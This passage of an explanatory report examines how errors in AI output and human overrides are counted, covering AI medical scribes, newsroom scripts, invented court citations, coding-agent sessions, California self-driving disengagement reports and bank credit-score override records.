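A positive covariance therefore makes the estimate too low. In the example, the reviewers' average catch rates over all 60 errors are 50% and 40%, so 12 errors would be on both lists if their successes were unrelated. The lists actually share 18 errors, and the extra 6 lower the estimate from 60 to 40. The covariance between two doctors' catches is likely to be positive if they have the same training, read the same fluent text and trust the software equally.

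False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the second reviewer also marks six sound passages as errors, that reviewer's list grows from 24 to 30 while the overlap stays at 18, and the estimate rises from 40 to 50. Biologists overestimate populations in the same way when a laboratory mistake creates a nonexistent "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. Dividing the work can also make the estimate too high. If one reviewer concentrates on doses and the other on names, their lists will share few errors even if both are thorough.

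The estimate alone doesn't show when its assumptions are wrong. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the approach to incomplete logs of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and a separate ledger kept the true number of actions. In a live test, the 95% interval around the estimate contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (Theodoro excluded 23 others because of problems with the runs). In a simulation with three logs, when the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one of them could never show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before.

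An organization can reduce the problem by choosing reviewers who are unlikely to miss the same errors. If one reads the draft as usual and the other compares it with the recording, the second has a fair chance of finding the dropped words. If both reviewers see only the text, the safest conclusion from the example is that at least 4 errors probably remain.

### Illustration: errors left in a clinic's signed notes

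To illustrate with rates from separate studies, suppose the doctors at a clinic find a potentially serious error in 5.3% of AI-drafted notes, the rate in the California survey (19 of 356). In 1,000 notes, they would catch about 53 such errors. If they caught one third of the errors, as in the Baltimore test, the drafts would have contained about 160, and about 107 would still be in the signed notes. If they caught 83%, as in the London simulation, about 11 would remain.

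There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 107. Doctors who sign a note were in the room for the visit and may remember what the patient said, whereas the Baltimore physicians were answering messages in a simulation. The California physicians were also filling in a survey that asked about errors, which probably made them look harder. Both differences suggest a catch rate above one third. But a clinical note is usually longer than a reply to a message, so doctors have more text in which to miss an error. Four planted errors in messages are also weak evidence of how noticeable an AI scribe's typical mistake is.

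The clinic could find out which figure is closer to the true catch rate by comparing 100 randomly chosen signed notes with their recordings. A checker who missed nothing would expect to find about 11 potentially serious errors if the catch rate is one third, or about one if it is 83%.

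## What has been counted so far in medicine, newsrooms, courts and software

Published figures on how people handle AI output variously measure errors that a reviewer noticed, edits, and drafts that nobody used. A figure therefore means little unless we know what was counted, out of what total, and by whom. Medicine has more of these figures than newsrooms, courts or software.

### Errors and edits in the California scribe pilot

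The University of California, Davis, piloted an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The pilot produced both physicians' ratings of the scribe's errors and the vendor's measure of the physicians' edits.

Taylor and colleagues asked each of the 31 physicians to rate 20 drafts. They received 356 ratings of a possible 620, despite repeated reminders and a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. Physicians looked for things the scribe had misreported, left out or made up, and for bias against vulnerable groups of patients. They rated each problem from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

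| Severity | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | Irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer |
| 2 | 34 | Electrocardiogram results labeled as echocardiogram results |
| 3 | 36 | Instruction to raise a dose if symptoms improve, contrary to the treatment plan |
| 4 | 16 | Instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan |
| 5 | 7 | No mention of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed |

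The 23 errors rated 4 or 5 came from 19 notes, or 5.3% of the notes rated. With a sample of 356, the true share could plausibly be from 3.4% to 8.2%, or about 260 to 620 of the pilot's 7,545 notes. That range assumes that the rated notes were typical, but the physicians were volunteers who had adopted the software early, and they chose how many notes to rate.

Each physician also judged their own drafts, with no second opinion. A false statement that a patient was taking methadone received a score of 3, and one that a patient had diabetes received a 4. Another doctor might well have reversed those scores. The 5.3% is a minimum for the drafts because it covers only errors the physicians noticed.

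Omissions were the most common problem, in 64 notes (18%), followed by invented statements in 41, misreported statements in 33 and bias in 4. But the survey defined an omission as information the physician would have included when writing the note without AI. A doctor who likes long notes could report an omission in a draft with no errors, so the 18% probably mixes errors with preferences.

The vendor's measure divides the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the length of the final note. In the 960 notes with individual figures, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Many of those 143 drafts may have needed no changes, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. If potentially serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rated ones, about eight of the 143 would have contained one. The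 number could be lower if physicians mostly left the better drafts alone.

The best evidence that editing doesn't track errors comes from the ear, nose and throat specialists. They raised no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data. Family doctors changed 8.3% and did report errors. Using edit percentage to find the worst drafts would have led first to the specialty that reported no problems. The specialist samples are small, though, and the rated notes may not be the ones with edit data.

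Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time to detect when physicians become less vigilant. This takes little effort, but a sudden rise in unedited notes could equally mean that the drafts had improved.

### Why an unused draft is not a caught error

Between October 2023 and August 2024, 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system received AI-drafted replies to their patients' messages. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) calculated from audit logs of users' actions that the professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* defines this as the share of drafts shown for which they chose "Start with Draft." The study covered more than 55,000 messages.

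The button records how someone chose to begin a reply, so the other 80.6% can't be read as errors that clinicians caught. Physicians tended to prefer short, neutral drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones, so an accurate draft could go unused because of its length or tone. The software also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and an error in a draft that nobody was going to send is not a near-miss.

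The count also misses errors in the drafts that people used. A nurse might click the button to use a draft, then notice a dangerous instruction and delete it before sending. The nurse has intercepted an error, but the log counts the draft as used.

Other hospitals have reported similar rates. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists trials in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the 17.5% trial, the researchers rewrote the prompt, and clinicians then gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but did not use drafts more often. Use later reached 35.8%, but by then 17 nurses had joined the original 27 physicians, and this change in users may explain part of the increase.

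In a simulated test in the same review, researchers wrote 100 messages from imaginary cancer patients, and physicians judged that about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. As a rough estimate, if the same share of the New York drafts were dangerous and clinicians rejected all of them, they would make up only about 9% of the drafts that clinicians didn't use.

### A fall from 63.6% to 7.8%, from 2016

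One figure seems to show that human review removes most serious errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes for dentists, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It cites *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors in Boston and Colorado dictated in 2016.

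Those notes went through a different process from today's AI drafts. A doctor dictated the note, software turned the speech into text, and a professional transcriptionist corrected the text before the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version of the note with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

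| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are therefore shares of notes. Transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41, and doctors then cut the remaining 41 by about half. An AI scribe normally sends its draft straight to the doctor, so attributing the whole fall to review credits doctors with corrections that transcriptionists made.

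One error that got past both was in a prescription for oxycodone, a strong opioid. The doctor had dictated that the patient should take it every four hours as needed, but the signed note left out "as needed".

The doctors' catch rate of about half is still useful because it comes from real work and was measured against the recordings. It lies between the one third in the Baltimore simulation and the 83% in the London one. With only 41 errors, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. The doctors may also have read less closely because they knew a professional had already checked the text, or caught fewer errors because the easy ones were gone. Speech recognition in 2016 mostly got words wrong, whereas a language model can also leave out a topic or invent one.

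Hospitals today can learn most from the study's method. Zhou and colleagues kept the recording and every version of each note, so they could tell which reviewer had removed an error and which had missed it. In a subset of 33 notes, each of two study annotators also missed about 22% of the errors the other had marked, though most of the errors that only one of them found were minor.

### Eleven primary care studies and no override rate

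AI systems that recommend a diagnosis or treatment should be easier to study than scribes, because a clinician either follows the recommendation or doesn't. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that compared care with and without such systems and found 11, published between 2019 and 2025. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI system or overrode it.

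Some of the researchers must have had at least some of the data. In one trial, software read patients' electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart and advised clinicians when to consider an ultrasound scan. Clinicians who took no action after a positive result received weekly email reminders, so someone was tracking inaction. Another program routinely compared its algorithm with clinicians' decisions. The trial reports could have included such comparisons, and DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early clinical tests of AI, covers both agreement and override.

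A trial with disappointing results is hard to interpret without an override rate, because clinicians may have followed bad advice or ignored good advice, and the two problems need different remedies. Naye and colleagues also found that only two of the 11 studies had specified in advance which patient harms to look for.

The finding applies to controlled comparisons in primary care, and the search ended in June 2025. There is plenty of data on override rates for hospital alerts that run on fixed rules.

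### Newsrooms: failed test scripts and published mistakes

In December 2025, *The Washington Post* launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to turn the paper's reporting into audio for individual listeners. Before the launch, staff tested the scripts by marking each one publishable or not. Tani (2025) obtained a summary of the internal review and reported in *‘Iterate through’* that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of testing.

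This is a count of refusals, and the newspaper's instructions raised it. Testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, in order to collect as many problems as possible. A script could therefore fail for an invented quote or for something much smaller. Staff described problems ranging from mispronounced words to fabricated quotes and commentary that presented a source's view as the newspaper's own.

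The published summary doesn't give the number of scripts. If each round had 25, the difference between 68% and 84% would be four scripts. A reader also needs to know how often two testers agreed on the same script and how many failures involved a factual error.

These failures were not near-misses, because the scripts were only tests. They are better evidence of what listeners were likely to hear after the launch. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much, but the product team recommended releasing the podcast with a label warning of possible errors. Tani reports that staff found mistakes in the podcast after it launched, and those count as escaped errors.

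Public lists of newsroom failures also consist of errors that reached readers. In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of AI mistakes at news organizations for the trade publication Press Gazette. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes a trial of AI-written news summaries in which an error got through despite safeguards. These accounts can show how a mistake reached readers. To judge how well editors check AI copy, we would also need to know how many articles were AI-assisted and how many errors editors removed before publication.

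An editor's rejection rate would not supply the missing near-miss data unless it came with reasons, because editors also reject accurate copy that is dull, late or too similar to yesterday's story. A newsroom could collect the data by adding one question to the rejection form, asking whether the draft contained a factual error that would otherwise have been published.

### Courts count the citations that got through

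Databases of invented citations collect cases in which someone cited a nonexistent authority to a court. Judges and opposing lawyers usually find these errors, so each entry is an error that the lawyer who filed the document missed. It can still be a near-miss if someone finds it before the court relies on it, as in the Tobosaru extradition case. The databases don't include invented citations that lawyers find and delete before filing.

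That makes the size of these lists very sensitive to small changes in lawyers' checking. Suppose AI tools invent 1,000 citations in a year and lawyers delete 95% of them before filing. Fifty reach the courts. If judges and opponents notice 60% of those, the database gains 30 entries. Now suppose that lawyers delete only 90% the next year:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by the AI tools | 1,000 | 1,000 |
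| Deleted before filing | 950 | 900 |
| Filed | 50 | 100 |
| Noticed later and added to the database | 30 | 60 |

The database doubles from 30 to 60, while a correction log at the law firms would shrink by only about 5%. The database would also double if lawyers checked as carefully as before but used AI twice as much. In that case the log would double too, so someone with both records could tell the two explanations apart.

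Publicity can also change the count, because judges who know about invented citations may look harder for them. Judges create a record when they mention one in a ruling, but not when they deal with it informally. A growing database is good evidence that the problem continues, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate per filing, because nobody has a count of the filings that lawyers prepared with AI.

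Overrides of risk scores are much better documented, at least in the American city where Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions.

### How often programmers stop, correct or discard a coding agent's work

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its work is unusually easy to trace because programmers already store successive versions of their code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, with data up to September 2026, from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. It matched the sessions to *commits*, the changes that programmers save to a project's history.

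In sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the work that follows. In another 45.7%, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model made these classifications. The participants were early adopters working on public projects, so other programmers may behave differently.

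A developer's objection to a coding agent's work is closer to a caught error than an unused email draft is, but it doesn't always mean that the agent was wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding-agent sessions for breakdowns that developers had objected to. In about 27% of the confirmed episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those, the developer had left an important gap in the request. For example, one developer asked for "pagination" and wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. It is hard to call that an AI error when no standard was stated in advance.

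The definition makes an enormous difference to the total. Baumann and colleagues have about 13 requests per session on average, so pushback after 46% of them would come to roughly six per session. Tang and colleagues confirmed 16,118 episodes, which is fewer than one per session. An episode can include several complaints about the same problem, and many of their sessions were shorter. They also discarded nearly half of the 29,896 episodes that GPT-5.4 had first proposed. In some of these, the model had objected to the agent's behavior although the developer had not. (The two studies also overlap, since 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat.)

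For near-miss data, the severity of episodes matters more than their total number. GPT-5.4 classified 90.5% of episodes as taking extra effort from the developer or reducing their trust, without irreversible damage to a system. But when experts labeled 100 episodes, the model matched their severity rating in only 64%, its worst result on any of the six labels. The two experts had agreed with each other on severity in 71%.

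A developer can also delete bad code without complaining about it. Tang and colleagues leave out such silent edits and rejections, whereas Baumann and colleagues capture many of them by comparing what the agent wrote with what the user committed. In sessions where the agent contributed to the committed code, 59.4% of all the code it wrote survived. Users deleted 29.8%, and either the agent or the user overwrote the rest. Some of the deleted code may have had bugs, and some may have come from ideas that users tried and abandoned.

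In the dataset's first release, in April 2026, only 44% of the agents' code had survived. The agents may have improved since then, but the dataset also tripled in size, so the later figure covers a different mix of programmers and projects.

A higher survival rate can go together with more errors. Users kept 65.0% of the agents' output when agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code (known as vibe coding), and 55.9% when people and agents both contributed. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the shared ones. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner can raise false alarms. Still, users who accepted more code apparently accepted more faults too, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher survival rate may reflect less scrutiny.

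Interruption counts have a similar problem, because they depend on how people supervise the agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. New users more often approve each action before it happens, so they can refuse a bad command without interrupting. Experienced users more often let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A company could therefore see its interruption rate nearly double as its staff gained experience, even if the software stayed the same.

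Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. This group includes both the agent's mistakes and facts nobody had told it. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Counting every interruption as an intercepted error would therefore greatly overstate how many errors users intercepted.

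Between August and December 2025, human interventions among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more plausible that interventions fell because the software improved, although Anthropic was measuring its own product.

Suppliers of coding agents have data on many sessions but often can't see what happened to the code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, but the company says it can't measure whether people later used the code or threw it away. Some users give up before there is any code to correct. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices failed without producing a line of code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These users rejected the agent's work, perhaps without finding out what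 was wrong with it.

A software company could combine conversation logs, which often contain the reason for a change, with commit histories, which show what the programmer kept. Reviewers could start with deleted code that the programmer had complained about, then check a sample of code deleted without complaint for errors.

### The figures side by side

| Field | Measure | Denominator | What is missing |
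|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: California AI scribe | Errors: 19 notes with a potentially serious one (5.3%) | 356 drafts, rated by their own physicians | Errors the physicians overlooked |
| Medicine: same pilot | Edits: 14.9% of notes left unchanged | 960 notes, measured by the vendor | Whether those notes needed changes |
| Medicine: New York messages | Use: 19.4% of drafts | Drafts shown to 75 professionals | Why they ignored the rest, and what they corrected in the drafts they used |
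| Medicine: dictation in 2016 | Errors: 7.8% of signed notes had a significant one | 217 notes, checked against recordings | The same comparison for current AI scribes |
| Medicine: AI advice in primary care | Overrides: no figures | 11 studies | How often clinicians agreed or disagreed |
| Newsrooms: podcast scripts | Refusals: 68–84% failed | Unpublished number of test scripts | Number of scripts and reasons for failure |
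| Newsrooms: public lists | Errors that reached readers | Unknown number of AI-assisted articles | Errors that editors removed |
| Courts: invented citations | Errors found after filing | Unknown number of AI-assisted filings | Citations that lawyers deleted before filing |
| Courts: bail in one US city | Overrides: 18% | 37,855 decisions | Whether each override was right |
| Software: pushback | Objections after 45.7% of turns | Claude Code turns in public logs | Whether the agent was wrong, and how serious it was |
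| Software: discarded code | Survival: 59.4% of agents' code | Code from sessions where agents contributed to commits | Why users discarded the rest |
| Software: interruptions | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Claude Code turns, counted by its maker | How many interruptions stopped a harmful error |

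## Two regimes that required override records: test cars and bank models

In most fields nobody has to count overrides, so the figures depend on what a researcher or supplier chose to measure. The exceptions were self-driving car tests in California and credit scoring in American banks, where regulators told companies to keep track of each time a person overruled the machine. Regulators replaced both sets of instructions in April 2026, within two weeks of each other.

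### What companies testing cars had to file

A *disengagement* is a switch from self-driving to manual control in a test vehicle, made by the system or by the safety driver, who sits in the car ready to take over. Since 2014, companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report disengagements every year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which publishes the reports. These reports are the best-known public record of people taking over from an AI system.

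The legal definition of a disengagement was narrower than the everyday one. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a switch out of autonomous mode counted if the car's technology had failed or if safe operation required the driver to take "immediate manual control". In a car without a driver, it counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. Under this wording, a driver's switch to manual at the end of a shift did not have to be reported.

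Companies had to report who or what initiated each disengagement that counted (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), the type of road and whether a driver was aboard. They also had to describe the causes in language a non-technical person could follow. Separately, they listed the miles each car drove itself each month. They did not have to report the car's software version, what the car would have done next or how badly that could have ended. Without the last two, it is often impossible to tell whether a takeover was a near-miss.

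The latest published totals are in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads between December 1, 2024 and November 30, 2025. The announcement gives no total for disengagements, and the mileage excludes simulations, private roads and tests in other states.

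### Why miles per disengagement can't rank companies

The obvious way to compare two companies is to divide miles by disengagements. The figures here are invented:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in self-driving mode | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Disengagements reported | 100 | 5 |
| Miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Company B looks twice as good as Company A, but its figure is based on only five events. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8,600 to 62,000 miles, which includes A's 10,000.

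More driving would narrow that range but wouldn't make the comparison fair. If B tests on quiet highways and A tests downtown, A's cars meet far more cyclists and double-parked vans per mile. Readers can't correct for this by calculating a separate rate for each type of road, because companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven.

Company A might also tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt, while B might tell its drivers to wait until the car is clearly making a mistake. Even if their software were identical, A would report more disengagements, though its tests would probably be safer.

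Companies also had discretion over what to report, since they judged whether safety had *required* a takeover. Suppose A decided that 80 of its 100 takeovers were precautions that safety hadn't required. It would report only 20, and its miles per reported takeover would rise from 10,000 to 50,000 without any change to the cars. Two companies could also easily have read the rule differently, since even the regulator has described it in different ways. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the legal text.

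Finally, companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under deployment permits, which allow use beyond testing. A company that moved its most reliable cars into commercial service would leave its experimental ones in the reports, so its published disengagement rate could rise even as its service improved.

The California DMV states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Comparing one company's figures across several years is somewhat more meaningful, provided its roads, its instructions to drivers and its interpretation of the rule stay the same.

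### System failures instead of disengagements

The new rules were approved on April 28, 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions took effect immediately and others follow in stages. The details of the main measures below come from the DMV's February description of the rules, which were then still proposals, and from its statement of reasons.

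| Measure | What companies report |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car gets stuck and needs manual intervention, which can come from a remote driver |
| Hard braking in tests | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher |
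| Crashes | Collisions, in line with federal crash reporting |
| Traffic violations | Notices that police officers issue when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law |
| Mileage | Miles driven in testing and in deployment |

The California DMV's reason for removing disengagement reports is that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, published in December 2025, the department explains that commenters had asked for reports of system failures instead. The commenters argued that companies were overreporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety, and that this could be a burden.

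The complaint is plausible. If most of the takeovers in a report are routine, the few dangerous ones are hard to find, as with hospital alerts that doctors override by reflex. But the old legal text already excluded routine takeovers, so the DMV could have clarified and enforced that definition.

The new definition also leaves out some of the most useful cases. Suppose a test car's sensors and computers all work, but the car misjudges the speed of an oncoming motorcycle and begins to turn left in front of it. The safety driver brakes in time. Under the old rule, the company had to report this near-miss because safety required the takeover. Under the new one, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The incident might still qualify as hard braking, but not if the speed limit was 30 mph or the driver steered instead of braking.

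Under the new rules, companies still have discretion, but they now decide whether the system failed instead of whether safety required a takeover. But the DMV will receive operating data monthly or quarterly instead of once a year, and it can demand details of particular incidents. A braking threshold is also harder to dispute than a driver's reasons for taking over, although a car may brake hard because of someone else's mistake.

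Miles per disengagement was a poor measure and dropping it made sense, but records of the takeovers were still worth keeping. The DMV could have asked companies what the car was about to do and how serious the result could have been, then had someone independent check a random sample of the answers. That would have distinguished a takeover involving a motorcycle from one made because a shift was ending. It would also have meant more paperwork, which the commenters wanted to avoid.

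### When nobody is in the car to take over

Safety drivers are temporary, and once they are gone, nobody aboard can intercept an error. Under the new rules, a manufacturer of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy the cars commercially. For heavy trucks, each stage is 500,000 miles. At Company A's rate of one disengagement per 10,000 miles, the 50,000 miles with a driver would produce about five takeovers.

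Of the remaining measures, immobilizations come closest to recording a catch. A car that stops because it can't handle a situation has acted as its own barrier, and someone then has to get it moving. But a count of stuck cars mostly leaves out errors that don't stop the car. If a driverless car runs a red light on an empty street without detecting a problem, only luck makes the error harmless. A safety driver might have braked and left a record. Without a safety driver, the error may become known only if a police officer sees it. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, officers have been able to issue notices for such violations since July 1, 2026, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

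System-failure reports probably won't fill this gap. The DMV's February list applied them to "drivered testing and deployment", but its final statement limits them to cases where a test driver takes over. The DMV announced no measure that counts when remote staff help a car that keeps moving. Still, companies now have to report more about deployed cars than before, when disengagement reporting didn't cover those cars.

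### How lenders count overrides

A credit score ranks loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, and a bank normally approves those at or above a cut-off score. A loan officer who approves someone below the cut-off makes a *low-side override*. Refusing someone above it is a *high-side override*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, recommended these definitions in OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997):

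$$\text{high-side rate} = \frac{\text{refusals above the cut-off}}{\text{applicants above the cut-off}}$$

$$\text{low-side rate} = \frac{\text{approvals below the cut-off}}{\text{applicants below the cut-off}}$$

If 4,000 people score below the cut-off and officers approve 200 of them, the low-side rate is 5%. Each rate divides overrides by the number of chances to make one. Miles driven don't measure those chances, since a car can drive a hundred miles without meeting anything difficult.

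The OCC also sorted overrides by reason. A *policy* override follows a special rule the bank has set for certain applications. An *informational* override relies on something the score doesn't cover, such as large deposits at the same bank. An *intuitive* override rests on "gut feeling". Banks had to review how overrides performed, and the OCC wanted a special report tracking them by reason.

The reasons can change the conclusion completely. Suppose the score predicts that 24 of the 200 low-side loans will go bad, and two years later exactly 24 have. The officers seem to have added nothing. In this invented example, the breakdown by reason tells a different story:

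| Reason | Loans | Bad loans predicted | Bad loans observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 120 | 14 | 4 |
| Intuitive | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 24 | 24 |

Officers with information missing from the score easily outperformed it, while officers who followed a hunch did much worse. The bank should consider adding that information to the score and should stop approving loans on instinct. The Riyadh hospitals could not have made this comparison, because the menu entry chosen most often, "Physician Approved Override", gives no reason for the override.

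The OCC noted that a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent until 18 to 24 months after the loan, and by then the bank may have changed its score or its cut-off.

High-side overrides are harder to judge because an applicant who gets no loan can't repay or default on it. Researchers have the same difficulty with defendants whom judges keep in jail. The credit-scoring company FICO suggests in *Model Management Best Practices* that a lender with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of those applicants and see whether they repay. At worst, the lender takes on some bad debt, but a hospital could not deliberately let through some of the doses its doctors wanted to stop.

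Bank examiners used override records to check the officers as well as the score. They could compare low-scoring applicants whom officers had approved with applicants from a legally protected group who had similar scores but were refused. If the refused applicants were just as well qualified, the overrides might be discriminatory.

### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

Regulators have disagreed about what a large number of overrides means. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, treated it mainly as a lack of discipline. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the FDIC's manual for examiners, states that a high volume of overrides "is equivalent to having no cut-off score".

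In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the OCC and the Federal Reserve put more of the blame on the model. The OCC (2011) wrote that overrides are a sign that a model "is not performing as intended or has limitations". Banks should therefore evaluate the reasons for overrides and "track and analyze override performance". A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, would often mean that the model needed revision. A similar rule from the Central Bank of Bahrain, dated April 2008, requires banks to track the performance of overrides separately.

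Overrides that led to better results than the model would have are much stronger evidence against it than a high override rate. People who overrule a model can do worse than it would have, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which doesn't mention overrides. The new guidance still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and listening to the people who use the model. But it sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticize a bank for not following it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 document, including the override formulas, in a bulletin of the same date, *Model Risk Management*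 (2026).

The new guidance covers AI models in general but excludes generative AI (such as language models) and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that scores applicants with a conventional machine-learning model can therefore apply the guidance, though it contains nothing about overrides. The guidance doesn't apply if a language model drafts the bank's credit decisions.

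Later in 2026, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examining how banks use AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". It covers credit decisions and has sections on human-in-the-loop controls and performance monitoring. The framework is a good starting point for a bank deciding what to record when staff overrule a language model.

### What happens when a low count looks good

California published disengagement counts by company, and a low count looked like good engineering. A company could lower its count by improving the car, but also by classifying fewer takeovers as necessary or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous. The incentive doesn't prove that any company used either of the last two methods, but readers who saw a count fall could not rule them out.

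A figure can affect behavior even if it isn't public. An undated answer on BankersOnline, a trade site, repeats "word on the street" that examiners, at least at the OCC, looked for discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores, but adds that the written procedures contain no such limit. A lender who believed this rumor had a reason to keep overrides under 10%.

One common way of counting would have helped. Some banks replaced the single cut-off with a band, say from 190 to 210, and sent everyone in it to an analyst. They then left the band out of their override figures. Here is how much that could matter, again with invented numbers:

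| Score | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 190 | 3,500 | 70 |
| 190 to 209 | 1,000 | 500 |

Without the band, the low-side rate is 70 out of 3,500, or 2%. With 210 as the cut-off, it is 570 out of 4,500, or nearly 13%. The OCC called leaving out the band inappropriate and recommended using the band's upper end as the cut-off. Banks may have left it out innocently, since they had always meant an analyst to decide those cases. But a record of human judgment is most useful for these borderline applicants.

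Whoever receives the override count therefore shouldn't reward people for keeping it low. The 2011 guidance was better than the FDIC's manual because it treated overrides as information about the model and gave loan officers less reason to hide them. But it may have given the model's developers more reason to play them down, so someone independent of both groups should count them.

### Finding out whether the override was right

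After a low-side override, the bank makes the loan and learns whether the borrower repays, which is the most useful feature of the loan records. A safety driver's takeover, by contrast, prevents the event that would have shown whether it was necessary, so a count of takeovers alone doesn't distinguish necessary ones from false alarms.

A car company can partly make up for this by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator without the driver's intervention. If the simulated car hits the motorcycle, the takeover was probably a near-miss. If it stops in time, the driver was probably being cautious. The result depends on how realistically the simulator models the car and everyone around it, and the company usually builds or chooses the simulator. California's reporting rules did not require such a replay.

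Loan officers' overrides were worth tracking because banks had to keep the repayment history anyway. For an AI scribe, the recording of the visit can show whether a correction was right, without a simulator or a two-year wait. An organization designing an override log should decide at the start what evidence will settle whether the person was right, and keep it at least until someone has looked at it.

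## Why organizations discard these records or never create them

Few organizations explain why they don't keep the evidence that would show whether a correction was right. A manager at Axon, an American company that sells software for writing police reports, has given a reason in public. The evidence for other explanations is uneven. Hospital safety staff describe incident systems that can't link a report to an AI tool, but the idea that reviewers avoid logs because they fear being watched is mostly conjecture.

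### How Draft One's drafts disappeared

Axon's Draft One works much like an AI scribe. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative without using the video. The officer fills in gaps, corrects mistakes and signs a statement that the report matches their recollection.

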